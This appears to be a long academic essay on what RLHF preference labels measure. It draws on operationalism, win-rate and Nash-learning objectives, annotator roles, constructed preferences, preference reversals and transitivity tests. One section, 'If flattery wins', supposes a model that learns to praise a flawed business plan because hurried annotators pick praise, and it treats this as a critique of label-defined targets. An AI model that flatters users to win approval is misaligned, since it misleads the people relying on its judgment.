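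But Bridgman worried mainly that scientists extend concepts to new situations without noticing that the old procedures no longer apply. For example, the eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, where mercury vaporized and glass melted, so he built a new scale from the shrinkage of pieces of clay. When he converted it to Fahrenheit, he got 21,877 degrees for his air furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell found Wedgwood's figures unbelievable, because silver melts soon after it glows bright red, and the converted scale put its melting point far above red heat.

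RLHF extends the annotators' picks in a similar way when the reward model scores answers that nobody has compared. If picks define the target, those scores are predictions that developers can check only by collecting more picks.

### A more moderate operationalism

Some philosophers of psychology still defend a more modest version of the doctrine, that researchers can, and sometimes should, define a concept by a test. For example, they might define depression as a score on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Their claims then go no further than their evidence, because the concept means nothing more than the test result. This version faces four objections.

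One objection is that concepts will multiply, because each labelling procedure would define its own. Defenders of the view reply that researchers drop definitions that prove useless and can work out how the others are related. Psychiatric researchers have calculated which score on another depression scale corresponds to remission on the Hamilton scale, even though the Hamilton scale gives more weight to bodily symptoms. Developers could do the same for two labelling procedures by running both on the same pairs of answers.

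Critics also say that operationalists deny that anything real lies behind the test. Moderate operationalists reply that they are cautiously leaving the question open. An early twentieth-century psychologist who had a set of puzzles but didn't know what made people good at them could reasonably have said that intelligence was, for now, what her test tested. If the results stayed stable and matched those of other tests, she could propose an underlying ability later. A developer can likewise train a model on people's choices between poems while leaving open whether those choices reflect an underlying quality in the poems.

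The objection that researchers could define anything as they like is harder to answer. Moderate operationalists reply with criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought a redefined concept should be exact, simple, close to existing usage and useful for stating general laws. Defining the better answer as the longer one would be exact and simple but far from what anyone means by "better". Researchers also need data to find out whether a definition supports general laws. But this reply relies on colleagues and the public to reject bad definitions, and they can't do so if a company keeps its labelling instructions private.

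Finally, measurement seems to require a distinction between accurate and inaccurate results, which disappears if the procedure defines the quantity. The moderates concede part of this. They can ask how consistent the results are when someone repeats the test, but they can't ask how accurate the results are until they propose something beyond the test for the test to measure. A developer who adopts an operational definition can therefore study the reliability of preference labels but not their validity.

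The defence comes with practical advice to name the procedure in every claim. "Annotators with these instructions picked the new model's answers 62% of the time" is a safer claim than "the new model is more helpful".

### Win rate as the only measure of success

Some alignment research comes close to this position. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask how to grade a language model using preference data alone. They divide such data into four parts: the prompts, two sources of answers, and the probability that one answer beats another. Developers choose the prompts and the sources, but they cannot directly choose the probabilities, because these depend on the environment in which they collect the preferences.

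Zhang and Ranganath place two requirements on a grade. If there is one prompt, one answer and one opposing answer, the grade must rise with the probability that the answer wins. If the model produces a mixture of answers, its grade must be the average of their grades, weighted by how often it produces each. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opposing answers. The averaging requirement reduces every case to single matchups, and the other requirement determines how to grade a matchup. The grade must therefore have the form

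$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\,\sim\,\text{model}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\,\sim\,\text{opponent}}\Big[h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $h$ is some strictly increasing function. If $h(p)=p$, this is the win rate, the share of comparisons the model wins. Suppose a model writes a rhyming poem 80% of the time and a loose one 20% of the time, and its opponent always writes a plain one. If the rhyming poem beats the plain one 70% of the time and the loose one beats it 50% of the time, the model's win rate is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 66\%$.

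The theorem shows what preference data can support without further assumptions, but not that winning comparisons is the right goal. A model's truthfulness, for example, affects its score only if it changes which responses people choose.

The data don't fully determine the target either, because the developer still has to choose $h$. Suppose one model's answers each beat the opponent 75% of the time. Half of a second model's answers each win 99% of the time, and the other half each win 45% of the time. The first model has the higher win rate, 75% to 72%. But if $h$ is the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the second model averages 2.2 and the first 1.1. Average reward, which RLHF raises, corresponds to the log-odds version when the Bradley-Terry formula holds. The choice of opponent can matter as well. If the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right, the same ideal model is best for every $h$ and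 every opponent, but the ranking of imperfect models like these two can still change.

RLHF tries to raise this kind of grade directly. DPO aims at the same ideal model, but the loss it lowers is not such a grade. That loss can improve while the win rate falls, because training may improve the ranking of two stored answers while making the model more likely to write a third that annotators would dislike. But in experiments with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, RLHF did much worse than the theory predicted, and replacing the learned reward model with the judge that supplied the labels didn't help. Across the win-rate methods, how well training had reduced the loss was a better predictor of the win rate than the choice of $h$. The judge was an AI model, so the experiments show how hard it is to optimize a stated target, but not what human picks mean.

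### Nash learning, which does without a score

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the reward score altogether. They train a preference model that reads two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the language model $\pi^*$ that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

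This describes a game in which each player chooses a way of answering and receives its win rate as a payoff. When both players use $\pi^*$, neither can gain by switching, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any rival.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference from RLHF with a population of three groups, recast here as readers of poems. One group, 30% of readers, always picks the loose poem over the rhyming one. Another 35% always pick the rhyming poem over the plain one, and the remaining 35% always pick the plain poem over the loose one. Each group picks at random between the other pairs. The loose poem therefore beats the rhyming one 65% of the time, the rhyming poem beats the plain one 67.5% of the time, and the plain poem beats the loose one 67.5% of the time. A model trained by RLHF with a Bradley-Terry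 reward model would always write the rhyming poem. The Nash solution is to write the rhyming and loose poems 35% of the time each and the plain one 30% of the time, which wins half of its comparisons against each of the three.

Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture better reflects the diversity of human preferences. It also changes smoothly if the group sizes shift a little, whereas RLHF can jump from one poem to another. But anyone who asks gets one of the three poems at random, whichever one they would prefer.

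Nash learning also suits the view that the labels define the target because it uses the probability that people prefer one answer to another, which doesn't depend on what other answers are in the training data. A reward score can change with those other answers because it reflects how an answer fares against them. However, a preference model trained on limited data may estimate the probability badly.

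The experiments are weaker evidence for the method. On a summarization task, the best Nash variant beat an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time, with an AI model as the judge. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison was not fair because the two methods used different learned models.

### Three roles for annotators

Neither approach explains why the picks of these particular annotators should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons.

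On the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. For example, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a language model they trained with human feedback in 2022, to their own preferences. When choosing annotators, they favored applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

On the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something the designers may not know. This can be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers who ignore the annotators' picks merely because they disagree with them are therefore ignoring evidence.

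Under the authority model, designers have a reason to act on the annotators' choices because of who the annotators are. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature". A single hired annotator lacks this authority, but a random or representative sample of the public might have it if the designers also agreed to respect its decisions.

These roles imply different ideas of a mistaken label and different ways of checking for one.

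| Role of the annotator | What would make a label mistaken | Is agreement between annotators a sensible check? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The designers would have picked the other answer | Yes, and so is comparison with the designers' own labels |
| Giving evidence about a fact | The fact is otherwise | Yes, because agreement suggests that annotators are tracking the same fact |
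| Giving evidence about a community | The annotator misreports their own view or misjudges other people's | No, because the community may really disagree |
| Deciding with authority | The annotator misclicks, has no right to take part, or ignores the question | No, because members of a legislature may legitimately disagree |

Annotators can agree and still be wrong, for example when they share a misconception about a drug, so agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct even where it is a sensible check. When the aim is to learn what a community thinks, Coyne recommends keeping the percentage who picked each answer, because recording only the majority answer would hide the disagreement.

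The authority model is the only one in which the labelers' choices determine which answer the system should give. In the extension model the designers' judgment sets the target, and in the evidence model the facts or the community's opinions do, so in both cases the labels can be wrong about it. The authority model treats labels more like votes in an election. Officials can miscount votes, but the votes determine who takes office, whether or not they measure which candidate would govern best.

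Coyne argues that the authority and extension roles are incompatible, because designers can't remove annotators for disagreeing with them and also treat the annotators as independent representatives of the public. Authority is compatible with evidence, though. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight both because it tends to be correct and because the jurors are randomly selected.

Developers often leave the annotators' role unclear. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without explaining whose standard of harm to apply. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree. A company might also present its labels as the public's decision while keeping control of them, and so appear less responsible for harm than it is.

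Coyne proposes matching the role of picks to the question. Designers can reasonably extend their own taste in matters of style, but they should treat picks as evidence when the question is whether a dose is correct. Whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy is a matter for authority. A pick between two medical answers may mix several of these questions, so Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on each. Someone must still decide how much each judgment should count.

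### Two screens and two results

Suppose a developer asks 2,000 annotators to compare answers A and B, randomly assigning half of them to each of two screens. The first screen shows the answers side by side and varies which is on the left, and 60% of annotators prefer A. The second screen always shows B first, so annotators must scroll down to read A, and 45% prefer A. The standard error of this 15-point difference is about 2 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

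A realist will say that at least one screen biases people toward a particular answer. Careless reading alone can't explain the reversal, because random slips would pull A's share from 60% toward 50% but not below it.

A strict operationalist will say that there are two quantities, preference on the first screen and preference on the second, and the developer has measured both correctly. The two quantities also fail Bridgman's test for sharing a name, because the procedures give different results in a case to which both apply. Li (2026) similarly argues in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* that alignment is always relative to a specified set of reference comparisons.

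The two percentages can't settle this dispute because they fit both descriptions equally well, but more data might help. Suppose the developer reverses the order on the second screen, and A's share rises to 75%. The average over the two orders is 60%, the same as on the first screen. The realist will conclude that position distorted the picks and averaging removed the distortion, while the strict operationalist can only add a third quantity to the list.

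A moderate operationalist has a better reply, which is that people who ask which answer is better do not mean to ask which one came first, so a definition that averages over both orders is closer to what they already mean. But if the average had been 48%, this reasoning would not have reconciled the results from the two screens. The moderate operationalist would then have to report both results and choose between them for a practical reason, perhaps by training on the results from the screen that looks more like the one users will see.

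### If flattery wins

The most serious objection to defining the target by annotators' choices is that the definition gives no grounds for criticizing an answer chosen for bad reasons. Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan. One answer praises the plan, and the other points out that it omits rent. If hurried annotators choose the praise 60% of the time, then under this definition the flattering answer is better, and a model that learns to flatter has improved. How often real labels reward flattery is an empirical question, but the objection holds as long as labels can reward it.

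An operationalist can reply that developers should use a better procedure, such as giving annotators more time and explaining what a business plan should cover. If 80% of them then picked the answer that mentions the rent, that answer would be better under the new definition.

But the operationalist needs a reason to call the new procedure better. The obvious one is that informed, unhurried annotators are more likely to notice the missing rent. If that is the reason, the omission is a flaw in the plan before anyone picks an answer, which brings back an independent standard. The labels are then evidence in Coyne's sense and can be wrong.

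Another possible reason is that the new procedure is closer to what people already mean by a good answer, since users who ask for comments on a plan generally want to hear about its problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes validity as a fit between a measuring method and the rest of a concept's meaning. This standard depends on what people mean and want, so it is independent of any one labelling procedure but doesn't require a hidden quantity in the text.

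The operationalist could also define the better answer as the one that fully informed judges with unlimited time would pick. This definition still relies on human judgment, but nobody can carry out the procedure. Actual labels become fallible estimates of a result that no one can observe, which brings back the gap between test and target that operational definitions were supposed to remove.

One could also defend the new procedure on purely procedural grounds, by saying that a body with the authority to choose it did so, as a legislature chooses the rules for elections. This defense requires no independent standard for answers, but it doesn't protect against flattery, because the same body could have chosen the hurried annotators.

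How much this matters depends on the request. A poem about a goldfish is mainly meant to please its readers, so it is mostly reasonable to define the better poem as the one they pick more often. But an incorrect medication dose is still incorrect even if every annotator prefers the answer that contains it.

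## The view that the question produces the preference

Few people have an opinion about which of two goldfish poems is better until someone asks them. An annotator comparing the two may notice that one rhymes, decide that rhyme counts in its favor, and pick it. On another day she might first notice the other poem's joke about a three-second memory and pick that one instead. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering, from whatever the question makes salient.

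The idea that people construct a preference when asked for one is a claim about where their choices come from, so experiments can test it. Most of the classic evidence comes from political surveys and gambling experiments conducted decades before RLHF. A developer who defines the better poem as the one people pick can ignore how they came to pick it.

### Answers from people with no opinion

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse used a study in which interviewers asked the same American adults the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

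Converse found that answers from the first interview predicted answers from the third as well as answers from the second did. If opinions had drifted gradually over the two years between interviews, the second interview would have been the better predictor. The only plausible explanation he could find was that some people had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. He tested this explanation on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power, and it fit almost perfectly. He estimated that less than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The explanation fit other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

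A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. Non-attitudes are hard to spot one person at a time. Suppose 20% of people have a fixed opinion on a yes-or-no question and 80% answer at random each time. A quarter of the random answerers, or 20% of the whole sample, would give the same answer in all three interviews by chance. Half of the people who answered consistently would then have no opinion.

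Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), instead attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague question wording and answer categories. Converse had anticipated this objection. People who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions, so the wording was apparently clear enough for people who cared about the topic.

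Newer evidence also suggests that better wording does little to make answers more stable. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, measured instability in 53 online surveys. Most asked people to choose between two options, such as two candidates described by lists of attributes, and repeated the same question a few questions later. On average, 23% of people switched their answer. In four experiments, rewording questions to remove known flaws made no significant difference. Jenke and King reject both explanations and attribute much of the switching to randomness in human choice.

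However, a switching rate of 23% is consistent with very different populations. If a person picks one option with probability $p$ each time, the chance that two answers differ is $2p(1-p)$. The rate would be 23% if 46% of people chose at random with equal odds and the rest always gave the same answer, or if everyone picked their favorite about 87% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires many answers from the same person.

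### A store of considerations

Some people who change their answers seem to have conflicting opinions rather than none. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, cite a man who told an interviewer that most rich people didn't deserve their wealth but was also angry about welfare recipients who refused to work. He couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes.

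Zaller and Feldman propose that most people have a mix of often conflicting considerations, or reasons for favoring one side of an issue. A question brings some of them to mind, especially those that the questionnaire or recent events have made prominent, and the person bases the answer on those. The psychologist Paul Slovic reached a similar view of preferences in general in 1995. According to *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), he argued that people don't have complete rankings stored in memory.

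The sampling model accounts for results that coin-tossing doesn't easily explain. In a Cold War survey, researchers asked half of the sample whether the United States should admit communist reporters, and 37% were willing. They asked the other half the same question, but only after asking whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, which most people favored. In that half, 73% were willing to admit communist reporters. The earlier question presumably brought fairness to mind.

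On this model, a choice probability partly reflects how much people think before answering. Suppose 60% of the considerations in an annotator's head favor the rhyming poem. If she answers from the first one that comes to mind, she will pick that poem 60% of the time. If five come to mind independently and she goes with the majority, she will pick it 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap between the poems nearly doubles, from 0.41 to 0.77, although neither the poems nor her considerations have changed.

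Wording doesn't always matter, though. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) changed the framing of questions in four issue areas, and support shifted in two of them. Looking back years later at his 1992 book on public opinion, he still thought the sampling model was sound, but he thought the book had understated the force of opinions that political elites can't easily shape.

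### The same options in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programs for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose A. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

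Perhaps one of these wordings reveals what people really want and the other misleads them. One way to find out is to show people both. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) includes an email exchange in which Kahneman described two informal observations of people who saw both wordings. In the first, people were asked whether they would buy a theater ticket after losing either the ticket they had already bought or the same amount in cash. Those who considered the lost ticket first often said they wouldn't buy another, then switched to buying when they considered the lost cash. Those who started with the lost cash said they would buy and didn't change their answer. Kahneman inferred that people regarded the lost-cash answer as more truly their own.

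With the disease problem, by contrast, people who saw that their answers conflicted were "dumbfounded" and did not think either wording revealed their true preference. If Kahneman was right about both cases, better wording can sometimes recover a preference, but in other cases people do not have one.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) compared people's choices between two bets with their bids for each one. The bets in each pair had roughly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2.

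In the first experiment, 173 students imagined playing the bets and chose one from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If prices reflect preferences and the same mental process lies behind prices and choices (Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum, 1992), someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students, or 73%, put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of students never made it.

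Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, but not far enough. For a bet that could win $16, that starting point is high. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and people can compare the bets feature by feature. One participant said that his valuation of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. Differences in the possible winnings affected prices but not choices, while differences in the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

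Carelessness does not explain these reversals well. Another 14 students received lengthy instructions, gave every answer three times and played for real money, and 11 of them still made the predicted reversal at least once. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen the safe bet all three times but had priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

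Someone who puts a higher price on the long shot but prefers the safe bet can lose points indefinitely. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, buys the safe bet back for 400, and starts again 150 points richer. Of the 11 students the experimenters interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more did so after hearing about this scheme. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

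### Why more data does not remove a reversal

Random slips make a preference harder to see, but they average out. Suppose bets A and B have values $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ to a person, and the noise in her choices and prices favors neither bet. Then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) > \tfrac{1}{2} \iff u(A) > u(B) \iff \text{median price of } A > \text{median price of } B.$$

If a person usually chooses A over B but usually puts a higher price on B, no pair of values for A and B fits both results. Collecting a hundred times as many answers would cut the sampling error to a tenth and make the contradiction more certain.

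Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random errors alone could explain their results. They assumed that each student truly prefers one bet in each pair, but misreports that preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. They could then calculate $p(1-p)$ from the data, where $p$ is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet. The result was above 0.25 in all three experiments, but $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.25 for any probability $p$.

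In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) asked 184 participants to choose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50, and to state a value for each bet four times. While 117 participants chose the safer bet more often but gave the long shot the higher median value, only one did the opposite. Eighty-five of the 117 chose the safer bet all eight times even though they valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay.

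Loomes and Pogrebna also inferred each bet's value from choices alone, by offering it repeatedly against sure sums of money. These values produced only 13 reversals, 12 of them in the usual direction. The long shot was worth £6.55 on average by this method, compared with £18.32 when people stated a value directly. For the safe bet, the figures were £8.18 and £8.87.

People's stated values were consistent across long shots. Those who put a high value on one also put a high value on another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But for the same long shot, the correlation between the stated value and the value inferred from choices was only 0.17. Each procedure was fairly reliable by itself, so reliability can't show which of them captures the preference. A realist could still conclude that the choices are sound and the stated values are biased. Loomes and Pogrebna use choices as their baseline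 but take no position on which answers are "true".

These experiments do not show that an annotator's picks between poems would conflict with her marks out of ten. People in the experiments were stating sums of money, and the cash prize was an obvious number to start from. In earlier work by Lichtenstein and Slovic, ratings of how attractive a bet was depended mainly on the probabilities, just as choices did. Marks for poems might similarly agree with picks, but a developer who collects only picks cannot check whether they do.

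### Is a wavering preference still a preference?

Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time can reasonably be described as weakly preferring A. Random utility models allow for this variation, and the Bradley-Terry model represents the 75% rate as a gap of 1.1 between the scores of A and B. If different considerations come to mind on different days but most favor A, training a model to favor A seems defensible, even though the annotator constructs each pick on the spot.

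Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for constructed preferences but point out that the model can't tell these preferences apart from non-attitudes or from the effects of wording and order. For example, A would also win 75% of the time if half of the annotators always picked it and the other half tossed coins, or if everyone picked A when it came first and tossed a coin when it came second. The reply also doesn't explain reversals, because someone with a weak preference for the safe bet should still usually price it higher.

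The economist Charles Plott offered a different defense in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but may not express them when a task is unfamiliar. With enough incentive and experience, they make "considered choices" that reflect these preferences. An annotator who wavers between two kinds of poem might therefore be learning her own taste rather than inventing it.

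The evidence on reversals gives Plott's view little support. In 1979 he and David Grether repeated the gambling experiment with stronger incentives and stricter controls, expecting the reversals to disappear or at least shrink a lot. Loomes and Pogrebna recount that the reversals persisted and that later researchers found them easy to reproduce. Sugden and his colleagues also tested whether repeated, paid experience removes other departures from standard decision theory. The departures often survived, in some cases even after people had traded in experimental markets.

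Kahneman also objected to Plott's method, which used rational choice to explain people's considered decisions and psychology to explain only their mistakes. He compared this with studying accurate eyesight and optical illusions as separate subjects. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distance accurately on a clear day. Similarly, whatever makes people notice probabilities when they choose between bets needs explaining even if their choices are consistent.

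Plott conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that experiments can reject the theory of rational choice when they test it directly. He argued for keeping the theory because no alternative achieves as much. That may be a good reason for an economist studying markets to keep it, but it doesn't show that a stable preference lies behind any particular choice.

### What would tell the accounts apart

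The accounts make different predictions about what happens when someone repeats a question, rewords it or gives people practice.

| Account | The same question again | New wording or a new procedure | A familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person's answers look like coin tosses | Answers still reveal no stable preference | Answers stay random unless the person forms an opinion |
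| Constructed preference | Answers vary if different considerations come to mind, but can be steady if the question prompts the same ones | The favorite can change in a predictable direction | Answers may settle, but different procedures can still disagree |
| Weak but real preference | One option wins a steady share, such as 75% | The favorite stays the same, though its share may change | Practice may reduce the noise but doesn't change the favorite |
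| Discovered preference | Early answers vary and later ones settle | Effects of wording and procedure fade with experience | With incentives and feedback, different procedures agree |

Repeating a question isn't enough to show whether a preference was constructed or discovered. The student who chose the safe bet three times was consistent, but his preference disappeared when he had to name a price. A more informative test keeps the options the same and varies the wording or procedure, both before and after people gain experience with the options.

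The kind of experience matters too. A cook who tries two recipes finds out which one she would rather eat, whereas an annotator who compares them on a screen usually cooks neither. After a thousand such comparisons she may be faster and more consistent, but she has had little chance to discover whether she would have liked the food.

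## Do the comparisons fit a single ranking?

Annotators can form their preferences on the spot and still choose consistently with a single ranking. A reward model depends on such a ranking because no set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

People don't always make the same choice twice, so researchers state the requirement in terms of choice probabilities. Two of their conditions are the Bradley-Terry model's predictions about order. Suppose A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time too, and strong stochastic transitivity requires A to do so at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. The triangle inequality is instead a limit on sums:

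$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1.$$

It has to hold for any three answers, however they are labeled A, B and C. The table shows the share of annotators who must pick A over C under each condition, for two pairs of starting figures.

| Condition | A over B 60%, B over C 70% | A over B 90%, B over C 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% | at least 50% |
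| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% | at least 90% |
| Triangle inequality | at least 30% | at least 80% |
| Bradley-Terry model | exactly 77.8% | exactly 98.8% |

The triangle inequality is looser than weak stochastic transitivity in the first column and stricter in the second, so neither condition implies the other. Strong stochastic transitivity implies both.

### Cycles made of consistent rankings

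The triangle inequality holds for any mixture of rankings because at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" can be true in a single ranking. The three matching choice probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, which can be rearranged into the triangle inequality using $P(C \text{ over } A) = 1 - P(A \text{ over } C)$. The mixture can be of different people or of one person's rankings on different days. The inequality also applies to every random utility model, because each draw of the random terms puts the answers in some order.

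Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate this in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) with a professor who lets a student suggest two meeting places at a time. She always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches beside a different one on each of three days. Her rankings of the alumni center (A), the library (B) and the coffee shop (C) on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over 30 meetings for each pair, she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a cycle that makes her seem to have no consistent preference. The three proportions are each two thirds, so they sum to exactly 2.

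If each option won 70% of the time instead, the sum would be 2.1. No mixture of rankings could produce that sum, because a person with a ranking contributes at most 2. A person whose preferences run in a circle contributes 3, so at least 10% of people would need to have circular preferences. Careless slips that were equally common on every pair could not explain the excess, because they would pull the sum toward 1.5.

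A two-thirds cycle is thus compatible with each annotator having a consistent ranking. But a reward model can't represent the group's majority preferences, because its scores put the options in order and a cycle has no order. Munos and colleagues illustrated Nash learning with such a cycle, among three groups of poem readers. Its rates of 65%, 67.5% and 67.5% also add up to exactly 2. A 70% cycle would be evidence against consistent individual rankings as well.

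### Tversky's gamblers

The psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences. Tversky used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Neighbouring gambles had nearly the same chance, so a person might overlook the difference and choose the larger prize. The difference in chance between the first and last gambles was obvious, so the same person might choose the likelier win. Someone who chose this way would prefer each gamble to the one with the next smaller prize, but would also prefer the gamble with the smallest prize to the one with the largest.

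Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to such cycles. Each person chose between the gambles in all ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between to keep them from remembering earlier answers. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it in most of the 20 trials. He found cycles in these majority preferences and concluded that some people's preferences were intransitive.

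With this method, a person who is close to 50–50 on several pairs can produce a majority cycle by chance. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed the data with a statistical test suited to the problem and found only one violation larger than chance would easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

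Regenwetter and colleagues also objected to using weak stochastic transitivity as the standard, because a person can break it while having a consistent ranking at every moment, as the professor's example shows. They therefore tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality, which yields 20 conditions for five gambles. Six of the eight people broke at least one condition, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin.

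The number of conditions a participant broke was a poor guide to how strong the evidence of inconsistency was. One participant broke six of the 20, but by such small amounts that sampling error could easily explain the violations (p = 0.34). Another broke only one, and the evidence of inconsistency was slightly stronger (p = 0.20), though neither result was significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 students and no screening. The students chose among Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, gambles with equal average payoffs, and gambles for gift certificates such as 40 movie rentals. As before, each student made 20 choices per pair. Of the 54 data sets, 23 satisfied every condition exactly and only two broke them significantly, both from the same student. In simulations with 1,000 sets of probabilities that broke the triangle inequality, the test detected 77%,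 so it would probably have caught large violations if many students had shown them.

Other studies of people had similar results. Four of 107 data sets that pooled choices across participants violated the conditions significantly, about as many as would be expected by chance. Two earlier studies recorded many choices per individual. One found no violations among five people, and the other found violations in four of 12 gray jays.

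### Birnbaum's objection

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, accepts that weak stochastic transitivity is a poor test of individual consistency, but argues that the triangle inequality is a poor test too. Suppose a person compares A with B, B with C, and A with C in each of 100 sessions. In 66 sessions she picks A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34 she reverses all three choices. Her preferences are cyclic in every session. But the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are each 0.66, and the triangle inequality holds because their sum, 1.98, is below the limit of 2.

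In a table of percentages, the professor's choices would look almost the same as those of the person who always cycles. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which choices occurred together. The surviving records of Tversky's experiment do not contain that information.

Birnbaum also questions the assumption that each choice is an independent draw from a fixed mixture of rankings. For 15 of the 18 students in the new experiment, sets of choices made close together in time agreed more than sets made far apart. If the draws were independent, 15 or more students would show this pattern about four times in a thousand. The students' preferences seem to have drifted during the session.

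The disagreement is more about method than about how people choose. Birnbaum prefers a model in which a person has true preferences for a stretch of trials but sometimes chooses in error. Cycles also appear rare under this model. In an experiment with 327 people, he and a colleague estimated that about 1% had truly cyclic preferences among the three gambles they analyzed. However, he points to one student in the newer study who chose C over B, D over C and E over D at least 80% of the time, but also B over E 80% of the time. The student made all four choices in 12 of 20 rounds. Birnbaum thinks this cycle may or may not be real, since a search through many combinations will turn up some striking ones.

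The evidence from gambles thus suggests that most individuals choose in a consistent order, at least within one procedure, but it applies only partly to preference labels. Each gamble had two features, a prize and a chance of winning, while two long answers may differ in accuracy, tone, length and many other ways. An annotator who judges one pair by accuracy and the next by tone has more opportunities than Tversky's gamblers did to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Even if each annotator is consistent, the combined choices of a group with different tastes may not be.

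### Why preference data rarely shows a cycle

Many preference datasets can't contain a cycle, whatever the annotators thought. A cycle needs at least three answers, so it can't occur when each prompt has only two. If an annotator ranks four answers, the developer can extract six pairwise labels, but these can't contradict one another because they all come from one ranking. Scoring each answer out of ten also prevents an annotator's labels from forming a cycle. Cycles can still appear when developers combine rankings from several annotators, but any inconsistency in an individual's preferences is lost before the data reaches the reward model.

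*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions, but most of them can't reveal cyclic preferences. Well over 90% come from SHP-2, a collection based on votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 treats one comment as preferred to another if it has a higher vote score despite having been posted later. Since the preferred comment always has the higher score, these labels could never form a cycle, even if every voter had cyclic preferences.

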